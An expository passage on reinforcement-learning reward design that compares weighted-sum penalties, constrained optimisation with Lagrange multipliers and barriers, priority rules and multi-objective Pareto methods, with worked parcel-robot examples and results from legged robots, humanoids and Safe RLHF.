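A limit on an average violates independence, as a simplified version of an example from Bowling and colleagues shows. The delivery company from earlier can run policy A, with 10 deliveries an hour and a safety score of 80 collision-free trips per hundred, or policy C, with 5 deliveries an hour and a score of 99. It maximizes deliveries as long as the average safety score is at least 85. It prefers C to A because A's safety score is too low. But if it flips a coin each morning to choose between them, it averages 7.5 deliveries an hour and a safety score of 89.5, so it prefers the coin flip to C. No weighted sum can produce this ranking, because the coin flip's total is always halfway between the totals for A and C and so can't be higher than both.

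A defender of weighted sums could reply that the company doesn't want to gamble with safety and wrote its limit as an average only for convenience. That may often be true, but legal limits and service contracts tend to specify averages, and a company bound by one must follow it as written.

Absolute priorities violate the continuity axiom. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) consider an outcome so bad that any chance of it is worse than any safe alternative. They show that representing such preferences requires a reward made of two numbers. The agent compares policies on safety first and uses the ordinary reward only to break ties.

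Few companies hold such absolute preferences about collisions, since every trip carries some risk and they send robots out anyway. With only a few policies to rank, a weighted sum can also imitate an absolute priority. Any positive weight on deliveries below about 1.33 ranks the four delivery policies in order of safety (C, B, D, A). This doesn't work for all possible policies, because two of them may differ slightly in safety but greatly in deliveries. Most priorities that people call absolute are probably just very strong preferences, which a weighted sum can express with a large weight, but truly absolute ones need another method.

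#### Preferences that depend on the past

The rule about keeping to one side of the road fails for a different reason. Suppose the robot drives down two streets, and the reward depends only on its current street and side. Keeping left on both streets must score higher than switching to the right on the second, so the reward on the second street must be higher for the left side. But keeping right on both must also score higher than switching to the left, so that reward must be higher for the right side, which is a contradiction. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) showed that some tasks have no suitable reward of this kind, and gave efficient algorithms that decide whether a task has one and construct it if so. In this case the designer can fix the problem by recording which side the robot chose earlier and making the reward depend on that too.

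Objectives that discount the future at different rates cause similar trouble. Pitis describes an agent that can work or play at each step. Play is worth 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work is worth 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. The summed values are 1.00 for playing forever, 3.00 for working forever, 3.20 for playing once and then working, and 3.18 for playing twice and then working. The best plan is therefore to play once and then work. But after playing once, the agent faces the same choice with the same values, so it plays again and ends up playing forever, which is the worst of the four plans. Pitis shows that one extra parameter per objective is enough to let the agent take its past choices into account and avoid this.

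Ordinary training uses one discount factor for every term, which removes the inconsistency but doesn't solve the problem. With a shared factor, the agent always plays, because 0.5 is greater than 0.3 at every step. If the designer doubles the weight on work, the agent always works, which is worth 3.00 by the original values. The theory rules out matching the best plan exactly here, but this is only 0.20 short of it.

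### Choosing terms and weights deliberately

These theorems leave the choice of terms and weights to the designer. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) proposes a procedure for choosing both, meant for people who aren't experts in reinforcement learning. The designer starts by listing objectives and asking why each one matters. For a self-driving car, avoiding traffic and avoiding construction both matter because they save time, while avoiding tolls and choosing fuel-efficient routes both save money. For each fundamental objective, such as saving time, the designer then picks one or more outcome variables as measurable stand-ins, such as trip duration in seconds or trip cost in dollars. This should keep out many terms that are only guesses about how to do the task.

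#### Selecting terms at the lowest cost

The list of outcome variables is usually longer than it needs to be, because some variables cause others. Shi and Knox draw the variables as a network, with an arrow from each cause to its effect, and assign each variable a number for the burden of including it. A selection covers a variable if it includes that variable or covers all of its direct causes. The designer looks for a selection that covers every variable that matters with the lowest total burden.

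In the parcel robot, abrupt changes in motor torque might cause both jerky movement and worn joints. Suppose inspecting the joints costs 10, measuring jerkiness costs 3, and reading torque from the motor logs costs 1. If torque changes are the only cause of both problems, a single torque term covers them at a cost of 1 instead of 13. The reward then has one penalty that favors standing still instead of two. If heavy parcels also wear out the joints, the designer has to add a term for parcel weight or for wear itself. Shi and Knox prove that finding the cheapest selection of terms is equivalent to finding the cheapest set of cuts that separates the sources of a network from chosen points, a problem that standard algorithms solve quickly.

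The definition of coverage is too broad, though. Shi and Knox give the example of trip time and collisions, which influence each other, and suggest keeping only the arrow from trip time to collisions. If trip time has no other cause and is the only cause of collisions in the network, a trip-time term covers both. But a shorter trip saves time and may make a collision more likely, so the one remaining weight would have to account for both effects. The two objectives would still conflict, but the list of terms would no longer show it.

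#### Fitting weights with preference questions

Shi and Knox set the weights by asking "would you rather" questions. Each question describes two made-up outcomes by their scores on each term, and a person says which is better. The answer rules out all the weights that would rank the pair the other way. The procedure selects each question so that either answer cuts the remaining region of weights roughly in half, and the questions continue until the region is small enough.

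The questions need no training runs because the outcomes are hypothetical. The number of questions grows roughly as n log(n/ε), where n is the number of terms and ε is the acceptable error. At an error of 0.01, going from 4 terms to 22 takes about seven times as many questions, while the number of pairs of terms grows by a much larger factor.

Shi and Knox support the procedure with proofs and known results from optimization, but they report no trained agent and no study with people. Their analysis assumes the answers are correct. They present it as an advantage that the answers can never contradict one another, but this is because each question splits the remaining region, so some weights remain possible whichever answer is given. A careless answer can therefore rule out the right weights for good, and no later contradiction will reveal the mistake. Earlier work by Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues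 (2017), which Shi and Knox describe as perhaps the closest to theirs, ends with probabilities over weights instead of a definite region, which probably makes it more tolerant of wrong answers. The answers could also come from a language model. In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3 judge an agent's behavior from a description or a few examples.

### One question for the parcel team

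The parcel team could have used such a question before adding the smoothness term. At that point their reward had a task term with a weight of 1 and an energy term with weight e, and they were about to add smoothness with weight s. P2 scores 8 on the task, 5 on energy saving and 1 on smoothness. P3 scores 5, 6 and 6. If the team would rather have P2, the weights must satisfy

$$8 + 5e + s > 5 + 6e + 6s$$

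which simplifies to

$$3 > e + 5s$$

The team had set e at 0.5, so s has to stay below 0.5 for P2 to beat P3. They set s to 0.6, and P3 won. If they really preferred P2, the 0.6 was a mistake, and asking them to choose between P2 and P3 before any training would have caught it. That one question is also efficient, because if both weights could lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the answer rules out exactly half of the combinations.

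The opposite answer would also have been useful. The team added smoothness because P2 was jerky, and they may have been willing to give up three task points to fix that. In that case 0.6 was acceptable, and the mistake was the later weight of 0.5 on low wear. With the other weights unchanged, P3 beats the nearly motionless P4 only if the weight on low wear is below about 0.26.

Even if the team prefers P2 and sets s at 0.45, adding low wear can still spoil the result. P3 scores one point more than P2 on wear, so with a weight of l on that term the condition becomes

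$$3 > e + 5s + l$$

and l has to stay below 0.25. At the 0.5 the team actually used, P4 wins again, by 13.1 to 11.45 for P2. The team's preference between P2 and P3 hasn't changed, but the new term has used up some of the room that the preference left for the other weights. The old answers remain valid, and the team has to check the old weights against them whenever it adds a term.

### Weights depend on units

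The main difficulty with this approach is that weights depend on units, as the delivery robots showed, and so do the limits that come from preference questions. If someone rescores smoothness from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 10, the upper limit on s falls from 0.5 to 0.05. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) argue that a reward of 7 means nothing by itself. Reward numbers get their meaning from the preferences they represent.

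Weights are easier to judge when the terms are in familiar units. If a car's reward loses 1 point per dollar and 0.01 points per second, an hour of travel lowers the reward as much as spending 36 dollars, and most people can say whether that seems right. Few people could judge a weight on squared joint acceleration this way.

Putting terms on a common scale also helps. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) describes search agents, which are language models that look up information before they answer. Their reward combines a score for the answer with a bonus for progress in finding the right material. Both lie between 0 and 1, and the bonus has a weight of 0.25, so a perfect answer always beats a completely wrong one. An answer that scores 0.3 can still beat one that scores 0.5 if its search went much better. To see how often the bonus changed the order, the researchers applied several weights to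 3,840 saved attempts, in groups of five, and counted the reversals within each group. This required no further training, and a team with a walking robot could do the same with saved episodes. But a common scale doesn't determine how much each term matters, and with 22 terms the designer still has 21 ratios to choose.

Weights that worked well on one robot can be wrong for a new one. If the new robot is heavier and needs twice the torque for the same movement, a penalty on squared torque becomes four times as large. Dividing torque by the motor's maximum, as Yu and colleagues do, cancels this increase only if the new motors' maximum torque is also twice as large. Running the controller at 100 steps a second instead of 50 doubles the number of times a per-step penalty applies, but leaves a one-time penalty for falling unchanged.

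Even if the units stay fixed, a new robot may be capable of things that the old questions didn't cover. Before the team adds the wear term, and with e at 0.5, P2 beats the other three policies at smoothness weights of both 0.3 and 0.4, so the team has no reason to prefer either weight. Suppose a better robot can also follow a policy that scores 7 on the task, 5 on energy saving and 4 on smoothness. P2 still wins at 0.3, by 10.8 to 10.7, but the new policy wins at 0.4, by 11.1 to 10.9. The team now needs to answer another question to know which weight was right.

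## The case for constraints in place of penalties

A robot's motor has a maximum torque. Using 60% of it instead of 50% usually does no harm, but a torque penalty reduces the reward for the extra torque at every step, and the robot may move more slowly to avoid the penalty. Advocates of constraints argue that many penalties in reward tables stand in for limits of this kind. If the designer writes the limit itself as a constraint, it stops competing with the task once the robot meets it. A limit in physical units also keeps its meaning however the designer scales the other terms. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, note that designers can even read some limits, such as joint ranges, from a robot's description file.

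A constraint suits an objective when the designer can name a level that is good enough. Not every penalty stands in for such a limit, and using less energy is nearly always better, however little the robot uses already. But the parcel team complained because the battery ran flat by noon, and a battery that lasted the whole shift would have satisfied them, so a constraint would have suited their case.

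### The constrained problem

The standard mathematical model of an agent's environment is the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a reward. A constrained Markov decision process adds one or more costs, each with a limit. The designer then looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{C_k}(\pi) \le d_k \ \text{ for every } k$$

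Here J(π) is the policy's expected return, J_{C_k}(π) is its expected total of cost k, and d_k is the limit on that cost. A policy is feasible if it stays within every limit, and an optimal policy is a feasible one with the highest expected return.

Kim and colleagues use two kinds of constraint. An average constraint limits the mean of a physical quantity, such as how fast a foot slides while touching the ground. A probabilistic constraint limits how often an unwanted event happens, such as the robot's body hitting the ground.

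In the parcel example higher scores are better, so the limits are minimums. The team maximizes the task score and adds one requirement at a time:

| Requirement added | Policies that meet all requirements | Best of these | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | P1, P2, P3, P4 | P1 | 10 |
| Energy saving at least 5 | P2, P3, P4 | P2 | 8 |
| Smoothness at least 1 | P2, P3, P4 | P2 | 8 |
| Low wear at least 1 | P2, P3, P4 | P2 | 8 |
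| Low wear raised to at least 2 | P3, P4 | P3 | 5 |
| Task score at least 6 | None | – | – |

The smoothness limit and the first wear limit change nothing because P2 already meets them. As penalties, the same three concerns brought the robot nearly to a halt. The comparison somewhat favors constraints because these limits are modest. When the team raises the wear limit to 2, it starts to bind and the task score drops by three points. If a customer then requires a task score of at least 6, no policy meets all the constraints.

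The loss bound caps how much a penalty can reduce the old reward, but limits have no such cap, so a badly chosen limit can do more damage than a badly chosen small weight. For example, raising the wear requirement from 2 to 3 would leave only P4, which has a task score of 1.

### A penalty weight that adjusts itself

Most training algorithms can only maximize a single number, so researchers turn the constrained problem back into a sum:

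$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J(\pi) - \sum_k \lambda_k \big(J_{C_k}(\pi) - d_k\big)$$

Each λ is a Lagrange multiplier, which works as a penalty weight that training adjusts. The algorithm improves the policy for the current multipliers, then updates each multiplier by

$$\lambda_k \leftarrow \max\big\{0,\ \lambda_k + \beta\,(J_{C_k}(\pi) - d_k)\big\}$$

where β is a step size. The multiplier rises while the policy breaks the limit, falls while there is slack, and never drops below zero. Researchers call methods of this type primal-dual, because they update the policy and the multipliers in turn.

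Suppose the parcel team sets only the energy limit of 5, with β at 0.1 and the multiplier starting at 0. P1 wins the first round but falls 5 points short of the limit, so the multiplier rises to 0.5. P2 then wins by 10.5 to 10 and meets the limit exactly, so the multiplier stays at 0.5. If the multiplier had started at 3, P4 would have won and met the limit with 3 points to spare. The multiplier would then have fallen to 2.1 in three rounds, and P2 would have won again at that value.

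When the team adds the limits on smoothness and wear, P2 already meets both, so the multipliers for those limits start at 0 and stay there. The final weights on energy, smoothness and wear are 0.5, 0 and 0, compared with 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5 when the team set them by hand. Constrained training still ends with a weighted sum, but a limit gets no weight if the policy can meet it without sacrificing another objective.

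#### Multipliers that don't settle

The procedure can fail even on this small example. Suppose the only limit is a low-wear score of at least 2. The procedure first selects P1, which scores 0, so the multiplier rises by 0.2 each round. Once the multiplier passes 1, the procedure selects P4, which exceeds the required score by 7 points. The multiplier then drops by 0.7, and the procedure returns to P1. The robot alternates between sprinting and hardly moving. P3 meets the limit exactly, but the procedure would not select it at any value of the multiplier.

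Over many rounds, P1 wins about seven times for every two wins by P4, so the average wear score is 2 and the average task score is 8. The team has to install one policy, usually the last one, so these averages can look successful even if the installed policy is not. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) raises this problem for language models, where a guarantee about the average over training is weak evidence about the final model. It proposes a modified update intended to make the final policy converge.

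Real policies are neural networks that change gradually, so they can often settle between such extremes. But Kim and colleagues describe multiplier methods as sensitive to their starting values and often unstable. In *ECO*, by contrast, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used multipliers to limit the energy of a walking humanoid, and energy settled near the limit at step sizes of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 after some early fluctuation.

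If no policy can meet all the limits, at least one multiplier keeps rising. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) caps the multiplier, so a limit that cannot be met becomes a heavy fixed penalty.

### Barriers

A barrier method penalizes the policy for approaching a limit, before it breaks it. Kim and colleagues use a logarithmic barrier:

$$\max_{\pi}\ J(\pi) + \frac{1}{t} \sum_k \log\big(d_k - J_{C_k}(\pi)\big)$$

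The logarithm falls toward minus infinity as the cost nears its limit. The pressure to lower the cost is 1/(t × slack), where slack is the gap between the cost and its limit. At the paper's setting of t = 100, the pressure is 0.01 when the slack is 1, and 1 when the slack is 0.01. A limit with plenty of slack therefore has almost no effect on training.

A barrier never entirely stops competing with the other objectives. When Kim and colleagues lowered t to 10, the robot kept large margins from its limits and followed speed commands less well. At t = 1,000, its unwanted body motion reached 0.45, above the limit of 0.35. They consider some of the barrier's remaining pressure a benefit, because it keeps reducing foot slip after the robot has met the slip limit.

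The logarithm is undefined for a policy that breaks a limit, and an untrained robot breaks most of its limits. Kim and colleagues therefore relax each broken limit to slightly above the policy's current cost and tighten it as the policy improves.

### Nine rounds with penalties and three with limits

The most direct comparison of penalties and constraints is in an appendix by Kim and colleagues. They first rewarded a simulated robot for moving forward at more than 1 meter per second and penalized it for torque. It hit the ground or itself with parts other than its feet, its feet slipped, and it didn't trot as they wanted. They fixed these faults first with penalties and then, starting over, with constraints. Lower values are better in the last three columns.

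| Round | Change | Speed reward | Body contact | Foot slip (m/s) | Gait error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0.94 | 0.32 | 1.10 | 0.50 |
| Penalties 1 | Contact penalty, weight 1 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| Penalties 2 | Contact raised to 100 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 2.10 | 0.50 |
| Penalties 3 | Contact raised to 10,000 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 1.23 | 0.49 |
| Penalties 4 | Slip penalty, weight 1 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 1.28 | 0.50 |
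| Penalties 5 | Slip raised to 100 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Penalties 6 | Slip raised to 10,000 | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Penalties 7 | Slip lowered to 1,000 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Penalties 8 | Gait penalty, weight 100 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Penalties 9 | Gait raised to 10,000 | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Limits 1 | Contact at most 0.025 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 1.44 | 0.51 |
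| Limits 2 | Slip at most 0.1 m/s | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Limits 3 | Gait error at most 0.025 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.024 |

Six of the nine rounds with penalties only changed a weight. With limits, each fault took one round to fix, and the final robot did slightly better than the one trained with penalties on every measure except body contact, where both reached zero.

Under the limits, trotting still conflicted with keeping the feet from slipping. Slip rose from 0.05 to 0.09 when the gait limit was added, but it stayed below its own limit of 0.1. In the penalty run, the gait penalty raised slip from 0.09 to 0.12, and the reward had no threshold at 0.1 to stop the increase.

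The count of nine against three probably overstates the advantage. The engineers started each of the first two penalties at a weight of 1 and multiplied by 100, and someone who began with larger weights would have finished sooner. They also got every limit right the first time. The comparison covers only one simple task, and the team that tuned both methods was proposing one of them.

In their main experiments, they trained seven simulated robots, six with four legs and one with two, weighing from 11 to 135 kilograms. Each robot was trained with three reward terms and 11 constraints, while the penalty-only system they compared it with had 12 reward terms. They changed only one of the three reward coefficients from robot to robot, the one on torque. They also adjusted some constraint limits, such as how high a small robot must lift its feet, and took the hip range of the humanoid Atlas from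 online videos.

Two of the four-legged robots, Raibo and Mini-cheetah, then walked outdoors on slopes, stairs and loose ground. In about 25 minutes of data from Raibo, violations of the joint position, speed and torque limits stayed at or below 0.007, well under the allowed 0.025. In simulation, doubling the reward coefficient for torque or smoothness changed the robot's behavior as intended without breaking any limit.

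Kim and colleagues also moved both systems from Raibo to Anymal C, a robot twice as heavy with differently shaped legs, changing only the torque coefficient, to account for the added mass. The constrained system followed commands about as well as before, while the penalty-only system did much worse because several penalties had changed in size on the new body. On Raibo, the penalty-only system had followed commands more closely, with an error of 0.36 against 0.50. Most of that gap came from the formula for the tracking reward, as the constrained system's error fell to 0.37 when it used the same formula.

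### Keeping the limits during training

A multiplier may need many updates to rise from zero to a useful level, and the robot can break the limit in the meantime. Violations hardly matter in simulation, but a heavy legged robot that learns in the real world can damage itself. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong, 2025) cites a comparison in which a four-legged robot trained with a barrier method committed about 1,300 violations per 1,000 episodes.

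ROGER recomputes the weights at every time step from how close each penalty is to its threshold. It divides each penalty by its threshold, squares the results, and adds them up. The sum is the penalties' share of the total weight, and the task gets the rest. If sideways tilt is the only penalty and a robot is at half its permitted tilt, the weights are 0.75 on speed and 0.25 on tilt. At the threshold, speed has no weight. ROGER uses a cautious estimate of each penalty to allow for the randomness of exploration.

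In simulation, a 60-kilogram robot trained with ROGER broke the tilt limits once in 50,000 time steps and reached 0.6 meters per second. With a fixed penalty, tuned by a search over weights, it broke them three times in 25,000 steps and reached only about 0.3 meters per second. The paper gives ROGER's speed as 50% greater, although by these figures it is about double. A physical robot of the same model then learned to walk from scratch in under an hour, without falling in any of five trials.

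In ROGER, a limit still competes with the task while the robot is meeting it, because the task loses weight well before the threshold. ROGER also assumes that the best policy incurs no penalty and that small changes don't destabilize the robot. A simulated one-legged hopper violates both assumptions. Trained with ROGER, it still travelled 20% farther with 57% less torque than with the standard reward, but ROGER could not rule out falls.

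### Later results on humanoids

Huang and colleagues trained BRUCE, a 70-centimeter-tall humanoid robot, with limits on energy use and left-right asymmetry. They first tried a fixed energy penalty at nine weights between 0.001 and 0.1. Low weights saved no energy, and high weights made the robot fall. With a limit of 60 joules per 24-second episode, the robot walked stably, and on hardware it drew 1.7 watts, compared with 3.9 for the penalty version.

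Huang and colleagues chose the 60-joule limit by trying 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 joules and keeping the lowest at which the robot learned to walk well in the allotted training. This search is much like tuning a weight, but with a limit in joules it is easier to know where to start and which way to adjust it. They also kept 12 other reward terms with fixed weights.

When they set five limits instead of two, the robot fell sooner, and no algorithm they tried met the limit on self-collision. They had taken the three extra thresholds from levels the two-limit robot had already reached, so a policy that met all five, or very nearly did, must have existed, but training failed to find it. They suggest that humanoids have a smaller range of workable motions than four-legged robots, but Kim and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid with 11 limits, so the number of limits can't be the whole explanation.

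Another approach, constraints as terminations, leaves the standard training algorithm almost unchanged. Each time the robot breaks a limit, there is a chance that the episode ends and the robot loses all later reward. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) recommends this approach and argues that multiplier methods become harder to implement and less stable as the number of constraints grows.

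In *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (2026), Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues built on this approach for the Unitree G1 humanoid robot. They replaced the smoothness penalties in the reward with limits on joint speed, acceleration, torque and abrupt changes in action, and set much tighter limits for the arms than for the legs. The chance of termination starts to rise when a quantity reaches 70% of its limit. On hardware, abrupt changes in the arms' actions measured 0.10, compared with 0.25 for a reward with well-tuned smoothness penalties. The legs' results were almost equal, at 1.03 and 1.04.

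The separate limits for arms and legs probably explain more of this gain than the switch from penalties to constraints. When Panchal and colleagues tested terminations with the same limits for the whole body, the arms scored 0.27, slightly worse than with penalties. They did not test penalties with separate weights for arms and legs. Their barrier setting also needs care, because training collapsed and the robot broke its limits far more often when the chance of termination began to rise at 50% of a limit.

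### Harm limits for language models

Chatbot developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and developers train the chatbot to score well on that model. If people judge helpfulness and harm in a single comparison, the reward model learns a trade-off between the two that nobody can see.

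*Safe RLHF* (Dai et al., 2023) trains a reward model, r, on comparisons of helpfulness and a separate cost model, c, on comparisons of harm. The chatbot is then trained to maximize expected helpfulness while keeping expected harm below a threshold. In practice, it trains on r − λc, where the multiplier λ rises when average harm exceeds the threshold. If one answer scores 4 for helpfulness and 1 for harm, and a more careful one scores 3 and −1, the first gets the higher reward when λ is below 0.5, and the second does when λ is above 0.5.

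Constrained RLHF, which Moskovitz and colleagues proposed in the same year, sets a limit on rewards instead. A reward model measures quality imperfectly, and beyond some score, further gains make the answers worse. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes how to find this score, the proxy point, by training models to maximize the reward and checking them against a more trusted evaluator. The final model then trains only until it reaches the proxy point, and otherwise stays close to the original model. Under such a limit, training stops pushing a bonus up once it is high enough.

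Later work mostly tries to strengthen the guarantees of *Safe RLHF*. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that the original method doesn't formally guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, and aims for a guarantee that holds with high probability. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) presents algorithms that need no separate reward model and proves that they converge. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) sets a stricter requirement, that every policy run during training must meet the limits, including those used only to gather feedback.

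Other papers aim to make the method simpler or reduce the computing resources it needs. *Safe RLHF* trains three models, and *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) criticizes the memory and computation this requires. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off while the model generates an answer.

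A convergence proof concerns the cost model's scores, so it can't show that that model recognizes harm. Some tests are also small. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, for example, uses a language model with only 70 million parameters.

### Strict priorities

Under a strict ranking, a lower objective only breaks ties, and exact ties are so rare that the top objective usually decides the outcome. If the parcel team ranks low wear first, P4 wins whatever comes second. Strict rankings therefore work better when the higher objectives have a level that counts as good enough. If any wear of 2 or less is good enough, P3 and P4 tie on wear, and P3 wins on task score.

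A ranking is most useful when no policy can meet all the limits. In the last row of the parcel table, no policy had both a wear score of at least 2 and a task score of at least 6. If wear has priority, the team keeps P3 and accepts a task score of 5. If the task has priority, P2 comes closest. Without a ranking, the outcome depends on details of the training algorithm.

The CRPO algorithm gives limits priority over reward during training. Huang and colleagues explain that when the policy breaks a limit, the update works only on reducing that violation, and if several limits are broken, it picks one at random. Updates increase the reward only when the policy meets every limit. In their tests, CRPO met the limits but switched between the two kinds of update so often that training was unstable. It did better on Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong's four-legged robot, with no violations in 25,000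 steps, but the robot walked only half as fast as with ROGER. A gated reward, which is given only once a more important term has reached a set level, builds a similar priority into the reward itself.

### Averages and rare breaches

Many of these methods limit an average, which can hide a severe failure. If 99 answers from a chatbot each have a harm score of −0.1 and one has a score of 9.9, the average is exactly 0, so the chatbot meets a limit of 0. The 99 harmless answers offset the harmful one, just as a speed bonus can offset a collision in a weighted sum. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* describes the limit on expected cost as a relaxation that many researchers adopt to make the problem feasible to solve. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* describes RAD, a 2026 method that constrains the distribution of costs instead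 of the average.

Limiting how often a constraint can be broken prevents this kind of compensation. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) sets a maximum probability of violation for each constraint on a two-legged robot. But a frequency limit treats a light touch and a hard crash alike. Even a low limit can also permit frequent violations. At the 100 control steps a second that Kim and colleagues use, a limit of 0.025 on body contact permits contact in two or three steps every second.

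The method of Panchal and colleagues ends an episode with a probability that increases with the size of the constraint breach, up to 100%. The limits are meant to hold at every step, but in simulation at least one arm joint exceeded its acceleration limit in 0.1% of steps.

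## The case for keeping objectives apart and mapping the trade-offs

Huang and colleagues trained their humanoid at five different energy limits, saw which ones still let it walk well, and then set the limit at 60 joules. A designer who fixes a limit or a weight before training has to guess how much it will hurt performance on the other objectives. Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning want to settle every trade-off after seeing the results, so they give each objective its own score, train policies that balance the objectives differently, and then choose among them.

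The main argument for this order is that choosing among actual alternatives can be much easier for people than choosing weights, which requires them to judge hypothetical trade-offs (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, 2014). Suppose a new train line would make a transport system more efficient but spoil a beautiful view. Economists could estimate the view's value from the fall in house prices, but a town council would probably find it easier to compare two finished plans. Shi and Knox's preference questions also rely on hypothetical trade-offs, since the outcomes they describe may not be attainable.

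Switching policies without retraining is most useful when the weights change often. For example, if a transport system pays for its pollution with credits that trade on an open market, the right weight on pollution changes every day with the price of the credits.

Hayes and colleagues give an example of how separate scores help explain a bad decision. Suppose a household robot smashes a vase, and the owner asks why it didn't swerve. If the robot was trained on a single sum, the owner can learn only that swerving would have lowered its expected return by, for instance, 3.451. With separate scores, the owner could learn that swerving would have spared the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by 0.5%. The owner might then conclude that the robot's predictions are wrong because it overestimates the risk to the dog, or that the weights are wrong because the risk was worth taking.

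### Compromises that no weights select

Training with many different weights does not always reveal every trade-off. Roijers and colleagues describe a mining company that can send its equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a site with less of both. Suppose the copper site yields 10 tonnes of copper a day, the zinc site 10 tonnes of zinc, and the mixed site 4 tonnes of each. The company has customers for both metals and prefers the mixed site.

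With a weight of w on copper and 1 − w on zinc, the three sites score 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. The mixed site never wins, because

$$\max\{10w,\ 10(1-w)\} \ge 5 > 4$$

The mixed site is still on the Pareto front, since neither of the other sites matches it on both metals. But it lies below the straight line that joins the two extremes, so a weighted sum can't select it. A team that tunes the weights would see the equipment jump from zinc to copper as w passes 0.5, and might conclude that no compromise exists.

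The dent can come from the reward formula as well as from the task. Leng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective RL for Integrated Command Tracking and Force Compliance*, trained a humanoid to follow speed commands and also to give way when a person pushes it. They convert the push into an equivalent speed and score each objective by

$$r = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(\text{speed error})^2}{\sigma}\right)$$

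Suppose the command is 0.5 meters per second forward and the push is equivalent to 0.5 backward, so standing still is the obvious compromise. If σ is 1, fully following either one scores 1.00 on that objective and 0.37 on the other, while standing still scores 0.78 on both, so equal weights select standing still. If σ is 0.25, fully following either one scores 1.00 and 0.02, while standing still scores 0.37 on both, and no weights select it. Only σ differs between the two cases. A designer who can't reach a compromise may therefore only need a formula whose score falls more slowly with error.

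### Averages and single episodes

A defender of weighted sums can reply to the mining example that the company could toss a coin each morning to choose between the copper site and the zinc site. It would then average 5 tonnes of each metal a day, which is better than the mixed site's 4. Roijers and colleagues show that for any policy on the Pareto front, some random mix of policies that each maximize a weighted sum does at least as well on average on every objective. A designer who cares only about averages can therefore ignore the dents in the front.

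Whether only averages matter depends on the customers. A customer with a warehouse won't mind if copper arrives only on some days. But a factory that needs both metals every day, and can't store them, gets nothing it can use from the coin toss. Suppose the company measures its success by the smaller of the two amounts, because each customer needs equal quantities. It can apply this measure to the long-run averages, or to each day separately and then average the results. With G for the amounts produced in a day and u for the measure of success, the two quantities are

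$$u\big(\mathbb{E}[G]\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[u(G)\big]$$

They rank the plans differently:

| Plan | Average copper and zinc | Smaller of the two averages | Average of each day's smaller amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper site | 10 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Zinc site | 0 and 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed site | 4 and 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Coin toss | 5 and 5 | 5 | 0 |

The two quantities are always equal for a weighted sum, so designers who use weighted sums never have to decide which quantity they want. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a commuter. If the employer is flexible, early days make up for late ones, and the commuter can plan for the average. If the employer fines every late arrival, each journey has to be on time. A patient who will have a treatment only once cares about that one outcome, and Roijers and colleagues note that tossing a coin to choose a treatment may be inappropriate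 in any case. Reservoir operators should never use a policy that might open the gates and drain the lake onto the town below, however good its averages are.

Some agents can balance objectives within each episode by alternating between them. In an example that Roijers and colleagues adapt from D. J. White (1982), an agent chooses at every step among rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). With a discount factor of 0.99, always choosing (1, 1) earns 100 on each objective, while alternating between the other two earns about 151 on one and 149 on the other. Alternating is better on both objectives whenever the discount factor is above 0.5, but the agent has to remember which reward it chose last.

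The mixed site is therefore worth finding only if every day has to be balanced and the equipment can't be used at both of the other sites in one day. So the example counts against weighted sums in fewer situations than it first seems to, but problems in medical treatment and safety often meet similar conditions.

### Choosing by the largest shortfall

A different selection rule can reach policies in a dent. The company names an ideal result, such as 10 tonnes of each metal, and looks at how far each site falls short of it. The copper site is 10 tonnes short of zinc, the zinc site is 10 tonnes short of copper, and the mixed site is 6 tonnes short of each. Minimizing the largest shortfall selects the mixed site. This is the Chebyshev method, named after the mathematician Pafnuty Chebyshev. With an ideal point p and a weight for each objective, it selects the policy that achieves

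$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_i\ w_i\,\big(p_i - V_i(\pi)\big)$$

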